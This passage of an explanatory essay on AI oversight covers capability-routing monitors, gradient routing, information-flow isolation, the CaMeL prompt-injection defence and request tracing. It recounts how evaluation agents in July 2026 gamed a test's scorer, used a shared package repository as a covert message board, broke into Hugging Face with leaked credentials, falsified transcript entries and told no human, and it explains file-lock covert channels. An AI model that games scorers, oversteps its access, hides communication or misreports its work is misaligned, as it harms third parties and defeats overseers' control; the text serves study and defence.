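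The monitor reads which labelled parts are active at each token. Activity in the virology module alone might mean that a student has asked about vaccines. Deception experts might activate when the model checks whether a claim on a website is true. Watts and Sokol think the most worrying sign is when dangerous knowledge and strategic reasoning are both used more than the task normally requires. If someone asked the office assistant to add up the quarter's orders and its hacking module ran alongside its experts on evading detection, it would be hard to think of an innocent explanation. The system could then switch off the module, block certain tools, ask for a person's permission or hand the task to a weaker model.

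If this worked, it would take little extra computation, because the model makes the routing decisions anyway. Watts and Sokol report that a language model that monitors another's chain of thought can use up to 20% as much computation as the model it oversees. It might also be harder for a model to produce a misleading signal, because it can't use a module without activating it, whereas it can carry out a plan that it left out of its chain of thought.

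The design is untested, and the nearest evidence comes from REX. Its labelled experts received 65–76% of the routing weight on biology text and 35–47% on cybersecurity text, compared with at most about 20% on general text. That looks promising, particularly for biology. But these are averages over documents that are openly about a subject, and the monitor would have to detect a model using its knowledge during an apparently unrelated task.

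Watts and Sokol propose five experiments:

1. **Detection.** Train a small modular network on artificial tasks and suppress its chain of thought. The routing monitor should catch clearly more uses of a capability than a monitor that reads only outputs, with a tolerable number of false alarms.
2. **Localization.** Remove a specialist module. Its skill should decline while other skills survive.
3. **Cost.** Compare the model with a standard mixture-of-experts model that costs about the same to train or run. The gap in performance should be small, ideally under 10%.
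4. **Avoidance.** Train the model with a penalty for using a labelled expert. The skill should get worse instead of moving to another part of the network.
5. **Conversion.** Add a labelled expert to a small existing model and repeat the other four tests.

They expect the detection and localization tests to succeed in at least some versions of the design, but are less sure about conversion. REX provides some early evidence on localization in a converted model. It suggests that conversion is possible, but that a lot of knowledge stays outside the labelled experts unless developers add an unlearning step.

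They say they would drop a version of the design if, in small experiments, its routing did not help detect the use of a capability and removing the labelled parts did not weaken that capability. The whole idea might not be worth pursuing if both tests failed even with the strictest separation, where all shared parameters stay frozen during training on dangerous material and the specialist modules cannot mix with others. They might also reconsider if the model performed much worse than an ordinary one even when its modules could exchange information freely.

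These criteria are fairly lenient. A version that confined the skill but produced a signal useless for monitoring would pass the first one. Watts and Sokol also expect that AI companies could reduce a high cost found in early experiments, but admit that this is hard to falsify without a large effort from those companies.

### Leakage and skills built from harmless ones

A monitor that watches the virology module will miss virology done elsewhere in the network. Watts and Sokol answer that GRAM and selective gradient masking have confined knowledge, at least in small models. They propose penalizing the network during training whenever it does well on a dangerous subject without the relevant module. They also argue that a model may rely on the module even when it could do the task without it, because it learned the task using the module.

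This last argument is plausible for a model that isn't trying to hide anything. For a model that is, what matters is how well it could perform with the labelled parts inactive, and REX gives a rough idea of this. After further training, Intern-S2 scored 78.6% on the biology questions with its labelled experts and 55.0% without them. It therefore kept 56% of its performance above the 25% expected from guessing. The other two models kept a little under a third. It is not known whether a model could deliberately avoid its labelled experts. The avoidance experiment would give some indication, since it tests whether training pressure can move a skill out of its compartment.

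A model might also build a dangerous skill from harmless ones, such as general chemistry and planning, without activating any labelled module. Separate components can combine in the same way. Watts and Sokol accept that this is a real concern, especially for developers who rely on deleting modules. When developers monitor modules instead, they argue, a model would find it much harder to become competent at virology through unrelated parts than to use the module it already has. A model with no knowledge of virology could still look it up, but they expect monitoring of its tool calls to catch this, and they note that language models can struggle to learn new subjects while working on a task.

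The reply depends on the router recognising virology in an unusual form. It also assumes that the developers anticipated the danger and created a module for it. If nobody labelled the subject that a dangerous skill belongs to, there is no module to watch. Shilov and colleagues also expect that someone could restore a deleted capability during a conversation by putting the missing information in the prompt.

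Confining capabilities to known parts of a network may even help attackers. If a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests were confined to a few experts, anyone with access to the model could switch them off. Watts and Sokol therefore recommend spreading safety training across the whole network. They also suggest that developers of open models might withhold the weights of the most dangerous modules.

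### Reinforcement learning, wrong labels and cost

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, could undo the separation. If hacking knowledge helps the model earn a reward, training may strengthen that knowledge wherever it is in the network. Watts and Sokol propose continuing to freeze parameters and mask gradients during this stage, and occasionally training the other parts to do worse at the dangerous skill. Developers could also test during training whether the skill has leaked into other parts, and return to an earlier version if it has. But a model might deliberately underperform on those tests, so Watts and Sokol rely more on prevention.

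Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether later training would strengthen or erode the separation in GRAM. REX shows some erosion under ordinary fine-tuning, even though the researchers had removed life-science material from the training data. Reinforcement learning on tasks that reward the dangerous skill would probably pose a greater risk to the separation.

There is better evidence that gradient routing itself can work during reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game in which it could cheat by rewriting the program that checked its answers. Their monitor detected only one form of cheating. When they penalised the model for that form, it switched to another and cheated on about 26% of attempts. They then tried GRAFT, which leaves the reward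 unchanged and lets flagged attempts update only a designated set of new neurons. After they removed those neurons, the cheating almost disappeared, including the forms the monitor couldn't detect, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

The result supports one of Watts and Sokol's rules, which is never to penalise a model for what the monitor reports, in case the model learns to hide the signal. However, Ward and colleagues confined a behaviour that the model was picking up during reinforcement learning. Their experiment on the arithmetic game doesn't test whether compartments from earlier training would survive the same process.

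Developers can't check trillions of words by hand, and classifiers make many mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite one for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. If a biology text goes unlabelled, masking doesn't apply and the whole network can learn from it. Watts and Sokol don't list wrong labels among the limits of their design, but the earlier experiments on this problem were fairly encouraging.

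Cloud and colleagues found that much of this unlabelled knowledge ends up in the designated part anyway, an effect they call absorption. The two-weight example shows how this could happen. If d has already risen to 2 when an unlabelled biology question arrives, the network answers correctly, so there is no error to correct and r does not change. Even if labelled and unlabelled questions alternate from the beginning, d is updated twice as often as r, and r ends at about 0.67. If the labelled questions were filtered out instead, the network would learn the full answer from the unlabelled ones.

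Larger experiments fit this pattern. When only half of the training data was labelled, models trained by Roland and colleagues scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for models trained on filtered data. For their 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues labelled just 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Removal also made the model worse at predicting the other words in text about hazardous biology.

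It is less clear that anyone could label strategic reasoning well enough. The experiments confined knowledge of a language, story topics, academic subjects and a programming language, which are all fairly easy to recognise in a text. Long-term planning and awareness of other people's beliefs appear in novels, business advice, history books and ordinary conversation. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that this kind of reasoning is harder to isolate than knowledge of a subject. Half of their proposed warning signal depends on it, so if the strategic experts were active in most tasks, the monitor would do little more than detect virology.

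The remaining limit is lost efficiency and general capability. Watts and Sokol hope for a penalty similar to the roughly 6% for selective gradient masking. They also expect to save compute by running only some of the modules on each token. The loss depends partly on how closely the dangerous knowledge is connected to useful knowledge. In REX, biology and health subjects made up 15% of the general-knowledge questions but accounted for 57–75% of the lost marks. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a desirable one. Monitoring avoids some of this loss because the module stays in place until something triggers the alarm. With its hazardous experts attached, the 35-billion-parameter REX model scored 80.1% on general knowledge, compared with 77.2% without them and 82.4% before the conversion.

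Developers would also have to change how they build their models, and Roland and colleagues expect that some would rather avoid the added complexity. Watts and Sokol think compartments will work best in models designed for them from the start, but they recommend testing conversions of existing models now, so that a company persuaded by the results would have less to rebuild.

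## Keeping components isolated from one another

Switching off the programming part in the reader's copy of a model achieves little if the reader can pass its files to a component that can still program. Preventing this depends on the second premise, that parts affect each other only through declared interfaces. Computer security researchers have worked on much the same problem since the early 1970s, when many organisations ran their programs on shared machines.

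### Confinement, separation and noninterference

Butler Lampson described the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed several ways it could. The program might save the data in a file that the owner reads later. It might alternate between heavy computing and waiting, so that another program on the same machine can detect a pattern in the slowdowns. It might hide a few digits in the customer's bill, since the owner receives a copy.

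The file and the slowdowns are side channels, undeclared paths through which components can pass information. The bill is a declared channel that carries more information than it should. Isolation only deals with side channels. The office assistant's reader could still hide a salary figure in the wording of a summary, which it sends through a declared channel, so somebody still has to check what that channel carries.

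Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. Few useful components could work this way, so he added a rule that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. An operator who confines the reader but lets it use an ordinary file-conversion service must also trust or confine that service.

John Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) proposed a standard for isolating programs that do need to communicate. A separation kernel is a small piece of software that runs several programs on one machine as if each were on its own, connected to the others only by known communication lines. To verify the kernel, an engineer removes those lines and proves that the programs can no longer affect one another. In the office assistant, the reader and the coder communicate only through the planner, so if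 the planner's lines are cut, nothing the reader does should affect the coder.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave "no difference" an exact meaning in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Component A does not interfere with component B if B's outputs stay the same when A's inputs are deleted:

out_B(w) = out_B(purge_A(w)) for every input sequence w

Here w is a sequence of inputs to the whole system, purge_A(w) is the same sequence without the inputs to A, and out_B is everything B can observe. Suppose the coder adds up some orders, the reader opens the payroll file, and the coder then lists the contents of a temporary folder that both can use. If opening the payroll file leaves a locked copy of it in the folder, the coder's list has one more entry than it would have had without the reader's step. The reader has interfered with the coder, even though the coder can't open the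 copy.

This condition is demanding because it covers every possible sequence of inputs. Tests can reveal violations but can't rule them out, so a guarantee requires a proof. The proof also covers only what its definition of an output includes. Murray and colleagues (2013) proved a related property for a working kernel in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, but their proof leaves out timing, so two programs on that kernel might still communicate through the slowdowns Lampson described.

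### Why shared resources leak

Two components can communicate through any shared resource that one can change and the other can observe, such as disk space, processor time, network queues or file locks. To use a file lock, they need only agree on a time interval. In each interval, the sender locks the file to signal a 1 or leaves it unlocked to signal a 0, and the receiver learns which by trying to open the file.

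Even a very slow channel like this can matter. At one bit a second, it would leak a 128-bit encryption key in just over two minutes. In a day it would carry 86,400 bits, or about 10.8 kilobytes, which is enough for the salaries of 540 employees at 20 bytes each. Copying a one-terabyte model would take about 250,000 years. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) accepted channels below one bit a second in most settings. That limit may be reasonable for large secrets, but agents that want to coordinate may need to exchange only a few words.

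Interference from other programs slows the leak without stopping it. If a fraction p of the bits arrive wrong at random, the most information that each bit can carry is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With one bit in ten wrong, C is about 0.53, so the sender can still pass on up to 5.7 kilobytes a day by using a suitable error-correcting code. An operator can do better by dividing a resource into fixed shares. If the reader always gets a fifth of the processor's time, its workload no longer affects the other four components, but they can't use any time it leaves idle. Shared services exist largely to avoid this waste, which is why engineers rarely eliminate all of them.

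### What CaMeL guarantees

Modern AI assistants can still have some isolation that does not depend on a model's good behaviour. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted data. It develops an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. If an employee asked an office assistant built this way to send a client the total from the latest orders file, it would work roughly as follows:

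1. A "privileged" model reads the employee's request, but not the file. It writes a short program that finds the file, extracts the total, looks up the client's address and sends the message.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the file and returns the total in a fixed format. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and the people who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the labels.
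4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's policy. If a value isn't allowed to reach the recipient, it blocks the call or asks the employee.

Suppose the orders file contains a planted instruction to forward the payroll records. The quarantined model may return a wrong total, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the whole program without seeing the file. An attacker might still try to change a value that the program uses. If the program took the client's address from the file, for example, the attacker could substitute another. The labels record that this address came from an untrusted file, so the policy can forbid sending anything confidential to it.

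Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated workplaces, messaging, travel booking and banking. In the latest version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, up from 67% in the first version. An assistant with no defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as that assistant on a typical task. For a company that handles confidential records, this may well be a good trade-off, because the protection does not rely on a model recognising an attack.

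The guarantee depends on the policy, which somebody has to write. If the policy lets client figures go to any address in the contacts list, CaMeL will allow it. CaMeL also doesn't prevent a planted sentence from making a summary false, and an employee who makes a bad decision after reading that summary has broken no rule about where data may go. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that side channels also remain. For example, if a program visits a website once for each unit of a private number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

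More importantly for hidden capabilities, CaMeL controls where information flows but does not reveal or remove a model's skills. The quarantined model might be an excellent hacker, but the design gives it no tools and only a narrow way to reply. The privileged model has more freedom because it writes the program, and CaMeL assumes that this model is trying to do what the employee asked. CaMeL also assumes that the interpreter and tools have no flaws a model could exploit, which has been harder to accept since the summer of 2026.

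### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents turned a shared service into a communication channel and used it to organise an attack on another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of their behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

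OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. For each task, an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access, and meant each agent to work alone. However, the agents could install software from Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI hosted for them, and Artifactory is not designed to hide one user's activity from another.

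Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and while looking they noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

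By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Nearly all the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's usual safeguards so the results would reflect its full abilities.

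The agents soon developed a division of labour. One agent with a particularly large compute budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them. When Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments that originated with this coordinator. Agents also set up mailboxes and rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. But the coordination often failed. Agents overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to pause, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal.

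Even so, the investigators judged that the group did things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, however long it ran. For example, an agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so it can't observe how the automated scorer treats that answer. Some agents volunteered for experiments that risked their own scores but would give the others information about the scorer after the volunteers' own runs had ended. The group also built easier versions of many of the programs the agents were supposed to attack, although the investigators never saw an agent substitute one for the original.

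This is a real example of a combined capability. Tests of a single agent, properly isolated, would not have revealed it.

### How the attack began

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task without attacking anyone. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not used the specified weakness. The group then put most of its effort into finding out how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

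Some agents thought that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent accessed data on one of the company's servers and shared its method. Hundreds of others abandoned what they were doing to join in. The share of active agents involved rose from about 20% to more than 90%, and about 700 eventually took part.

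The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected group of machines. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasons that 100 agents gave, all of which had joined at the busiest time. By this classification, 97 agents cited access to the scorer or information about it, 89 cited solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 cited a wish to help other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators had little time to check the classifications.

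Many agents acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. One stopped for this reason but continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The unauthorised attack was also unnecessary, because OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

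### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The July board followed an earlier one in Artifactory, where agents began leaving notes for one another during training runs in May. OpenAI had several opportunities to respond before the attack.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start exchanging notes in Artifactory | OpenAI reports none |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage do not know how significant the communication is |
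| 27 June | A security tool detects suspicious network activity, and staff trace it to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' activity, and staff find that someone has gained administrator access | OpenAI takes it offline, revokes credentials and rebuilds it, which erases the board |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents create a new board | OpenAI reports none |
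| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locks them out on 13 July and discloses the breach on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flags unusual use of Artifactory credentials | OpenAI begins stopping the tests and connects its agents to the breach |

OpenAI therefore detected the activity eight days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face, when Hugging Face had already announced the breach. The June alert is perhaps the most worrying entry, because staff found both the side channel and the test responsible for it, but judged it to be a network security problem and let the agents continue.

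OpenAI had models that monitored other agents' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents were often explicit about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, after learning what to look for.

The records were not fully reliable either. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries about what an agent had done. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests in which the agents apparently aimed to fool the automated scorer, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless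 its graders and monitors use different records. An operator checking whether isolation has failed would be safer with a log that the isolated components cannot reach.

### The agents that declined

Some agents found the board and refused to join the attack. One called it "clearly infrastructure hacking" in its chain of thought and concluded that it should not take part. Others objected to particular actions. When an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. The vetoing agent had itself found the Hugging Face credentials, so its objection did not extend to the rest of the attack.

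None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six cases. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. One noted that there was no user to notify. Isolation may have contributed, since OpenAI had given the agents no official way to talk to anyone while they worked. An operator could easily add a declared channel for reporting problems, but it would help only if agents chose to use it.

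### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and accepted no payment apart from computing credits for the analysis. The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six were similar to questions in an earlier post by the investigators, and OpenAI requested the other. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they indicate, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They concentrated on 7–13 July, so they did not cover the message boards in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

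The investigators worked from a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI had mostly selected by searching for agents that used the board. To check whether they were missing many participants, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. However, most of the transcripts were missing some of the agent's actions, and agents also communicated outside the board.

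The transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators delegated much of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were analysing. The investigators did not catch any of the copies lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed if one had.

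These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes fairly directly from the copy of the board, and the damage to Hugging Face left evidence outside OpenAI. Claims about why agents joined, or how rarely they tried to deceive people, depend much more on the judgement of the models that did the analysis.

### What isolation would have required

The agents were separate runs of two models, working on separate tasks. OpenAI had tried to ensure that they could not affect one another, so the incident is a fairly direct test of isolation. It provides little evidence about how a planner or a reviewer would behave, because the agents were not parts of a modular system.

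The boards initially worked without a break-in. In May, the agents used credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software, and the July board needed only the permissions for the same job. The design itself violated Goguen and Meseguer's condition, which could have been checked before any agent ran, because deleting one agent's inputs changes the contents of Artifactory and other agents can see the difference. In Rushby's terms, OpenAI had put the agents on separate machines but had not accounted for the communication line through the package service. A diagram that included Artifactory as a component would have shown that it connected all the agents.

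Erasing the first board did not remove this connection, and it may have come too late to change what the agents had learned. OpenAI found that a training run behind the internal model had rewarded some unauthorised communication, and that the more serious forms became more common as training continued. The agents that tried to coordinate in July had therefore already learned from relevant experience in training. Separately, on 19 July, agents running on another internal model used material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory to regain administrator access. To isolate one run from the next, an operator has to clear the shared stores and consider what the model learned while they were open.

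OpenAI emphasises that the circumstances were unusual, because the agents had impossible tasks, very large budgets and none of the safeguards that surround its products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The components of an office assistant would usually have solvable tasks and less reason to try to break out. A similar incident is therefore less likely in a product, but an operator that runs millions of tasks might still see one even after a reduction of that size.

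The company has since removed Artifactory from the environment where it runs these agents. It now requires stronger sandboxes for risky code, with two independent layers of network controls, so that a flaw in one should not be enough to let an agent out. This closes the route the agents used in July, but agents can use other shared services in the same way. In September 2026, a group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported a second message board on a little-used German wiki. Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026) reports that agents without permission to write to websites had posted there about 18,000 times. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September and said that companies needed to be more open about such behaviour.

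Cotra told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look harder for holes if their motives stay the same. Her argument applies most strongly to general agents that can write and run code. A component that only copied dates and amounts into a form could not search a package service for flaws, so ordinary isolation might be enough for it. If every component is a highly capable general model in a narrow role, the operator needs isolation that can withstand a skilled attacker and must strengthen it whenever the model improves.

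## What monitors can see in a distributed system

An operator that can't be sure its components are isolated will at least want to know when one of them misbehaves. If recorded activity shows what the system is doing (the third premise), the operator can find out from its records. The records must contain the evidence, and somebody must notice it.

### Observability in control theory

Control engineers have an exact test for whether measurements reveal the internal state of a system, which Rudolf Kálmán introduced around 1960. Suppose n numbers describe a machine's state, such as its temperatures and pressures, and sensors measure only some of them. In the simplest (linear) case, the machine follows two equations:

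x(t+1) = A x(t)
y(t) = C x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of n state numbers at step t, and y(t) is the list of sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes in one step, and C describes how the state affects the sensors. The engineer knows both matrices and wants to work out the starting state x(0). The readings are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on, so she stacks the matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹. If the stacked matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent, only one starting state fits the readings and the system is observable. If the rank is lower, more readings won't help, because the rows they add are combinations of the earlier ones.

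Suppose a machine has two state numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a sensor that measures only x₁, so that C = (1 0). If A = ((1, 0), (0, 2)), x₁ stays constant and x₂ doubles at every step. CA is then (1 0), the same as C, so the stacked matrix has rank 1. If x₂ starts at 1, it passes a million after 20 steps without changing the reading. With any diagonal A, neither number affects the other, so x₂ never changes the reading.

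If A = ((1, 1), (0, 1)) instead, each step adds x₂ to x₁. CA is now (1 1), which is independent of (1 0), so the rank is 2. When the sensor reads 3 and then 5, the engineer knows x₂ is 2, although no sensor measures it.

This is only an analogy for AI oversight. Neural networks are not linear, a capability is not a number that changes over time, and overseers have no equivalent of A. But the lesson seems to carry over. Monitoring records capabilities in use, so an unused capability, like x₂ in the diagonal case, leaves no trace. If the office assistant's reader can program but never does, its logs will look the same as those of a reader that can't, and a year of logs will reveal no more about this ability than a day of them. To find the ability, the operator has to make it affect a measurement, by testing the reader on programming or examining the network itself.

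Combined capabilities have the same problem, because the logs contain no sign that the reader and the mail sender can together leak a salary until they do it. So even perfect records would support the premise only as worded, because they would show what the system is doing but not what else it could do.

### Following a request through the system

Software companies have been collecting records from distributed systems for a long time, because a single web search can involve hundreds of programs on different machines. Sigelman and colleagues (2010) described Google's method in *Dapper*. The first program to receive a request gives it a number, and every program passes that number along whenever it asks another for help. Each one records its piece of the work, called a span, together with the request number and the span that asked for it. Engineers can then reassemble the whole request, which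 they call a trace. A trace of the office assistant's note to a client might look like this:

| Span | Requested by | Component | Start | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee | Planner | 10:02:00 | Divides up the request |
| 2 | Span 1 | Reader | 10:02:03 | Opens the orders file and the payroll file |
| 3 | Span 1 | Coder | 10:02:15 | Adds up the orders |
| 4 | Span 1 | Reviewer | 10:02:31 | Approves the draft |
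| 5 | Span 4 | Mail sender | 10:02:34 | Sends the note to the client |

Each line would look normal in its own component's log. The reader opens the payroll file every day for the payroll staff, and the mail sender often writes to clients. Only the trace shows that the reader opened the payroll file while working on a client's note. Modular systems therefore give an operator a reasonable chance of noticing a dangerous combination the first time it occurs.

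But tracing depends on isolation, because the request number travels only through declared interfaces. If the reader leaves a figure in a shared folder and the coder picks it up, the trace won't connect the two. In July 2026, a trace of each OpenAI agent's run would probably have shown files going to and from the package service, but not linked them to other agents' runs.

Companies also tend not to keep every trace. The first version of Dapper that Google used in production recorded about one request in 1,024. That is enough to find a program that is repeatedly slow, but it would almost certainly miss a single leak, so an operator looking for rare misconduct has to keep every trace.

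### Order without a shared clock

The timestamps in a trace come from different machines, whose clocks differ slightly. If the reader's clock is five seconds slow, the log will show the reader opening the payroll file before the planner asked for anything. An investigator might then conclude that the reader acted on its own.

Leslie Lamport showed how to avoid this in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). In his definition, one event happened before another if the same component did both in that order, if the first was sending a message and the second was receiving it, or if a chain of such steps connects them. When no chain connects two events, Lamport calls them concurrent, and overseers cannot tell from the records which came first.

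Components can keep track of this order with simple counters. Each component adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the result to its messages. A component that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own count and the attached one. If the planner sends a request at 12 and the reader's counter stands at 7, the reader records the arrival as 13, so whatever it does in response has a higher number than the request. (The reverse doesn't hold, since a higher number does not prove that one event followed from another.)

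Lamport also described how this can fail. Someone enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters another request elsewhere. The system may put the friend's request first, because the phone call happened outside the system. Agents that communicate through a side channel create the same problem, and an investigator could easily mistake coordinated action for a coincidence.

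No observer can see the whole system at a single instant, because reports take time to arrive and components keep working in the meantime. Suppose the assistant has a single permission to send mail, which the reviewer hands to the mail sender. A monitor that checks the reviewer just before the handover and the mail sender just after it will count two permissions. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives a procedure for collecting a consistent picture, in which every message received has also been sent. But the picture shows a state that the system could have passed through and may never have been in.

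A monitor's delay hardly matters in a slow system. But if an agent acts every two seconds and the monitor takes 30 seconds to respond, the agent will have taken 15 more actions before anyone can stop it. A check at the interface, such as the reviewer, can block a message before it leaves. It has less context than a monitor that waits for the full trace, so an operator will probably want both.

### Agents with different owners

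Tracing also requires someone who can collect all the records. When the office assistant writes to a supplier's agent, each company has only its own half of the records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three kinds of measures that could help as agents are used more widely.

An agent identifier lets other parties know that they are dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in a request to a website. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" listing details such as the agent's goals, permissions and tools, test results for the underlying model, past incidents, and who is responsible for the agent. A bank that received a suspicious payment request could then contact the company running the agent.

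Real-time monitoring works best for clear rules, such as spending limits, because the monitor has to decide immediately. Some problems are visible only when a monitor looks at several agents together. For example, many agents raising their prices at the same time may be colluding, even though each increase would be unremarkable on its own. A monitor could use identifiers to work out which agents had dealt with one another.

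Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. The company running an agent can log nearly everything the agent does, but a tool's provider sees only the requests to that tool. Investigators may need to combine both sets of logs, and to keep them long after the agent has stopped, since some harms take months to appear. They would also need to know whether the agent had created other agents. Chan and colleagues note that there was no established way to detect this.

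Developers have adopted parts of all three. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically so that websites can recognise them. Google's A2A protocol, a 2025 standard for communication between agents, also uses an "agent card", but the card mainly lists an agent's skills and how to connect to it, much less than Chan and colleagues proposed. OpenAI now monitors all use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, including use by customers. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically.

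These measures work best when a company runs the agent for its users. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the identifier, the monitor and the logs. A user might also assemble an agent from several companies' services, none of which looks important enough to monitor closely. This is another case of the combined capability problem, and here no operator can see the combination.

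Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to regain some visibility. Providers of computing power could ask large customers to show that they monitor their agents, and providers of tools could refuse agents without identifiers. Computing providers would miss small deployments, and an agent can avoid a tool provider's check by using the ordinary website as a person would. Both measures also carry a risk of surveillance, because records of what somebody's assistant does are close to records of what that person does. Some business customers therefore pay for services that keep no logs. Real-time monitoring can still run on these services, but if it misses something, there are no logs to check afterwards.

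### What each kind of record shows

Within one company's system, the operator can choose between records of quite different kinds.

| Record | Example from the office assistant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The reader opened the payroll file | Why it did so, and whether bad work was deliberate |
| Messages | The summary the reader sent to the planner | Reasoning inside a component, and information hidden in innocent wording |
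| Chain of thought | The reader's notes on which files it needs | Anything the model works out without writing it down, or describes misleadingly |
| Internal activity | A sign that the reader is using programming knowledge | Anything for which nobody has built a detector |

Actions are the hardest evidence to fake, because a file either was sent outside the organization or wasn't, but they reveal little about motive. If a coding module gets a total wrong, the log of its actions will look much the same whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

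Internal activity could reveal more, and developers can read some of it with activation probes, simple classifiers that detect a chosen property. Watts and Sokol note that probes work even when a model writes nothing down, but need labelled examples of the behaviour and will probably struggle with risks nobody anticipated.

A company that rents its models usually can't inspect their internal activity, and it may get only a summary of their chains of thought. Even professional evaluators face such limits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to the chain of thought of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol.

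### Chains of thought

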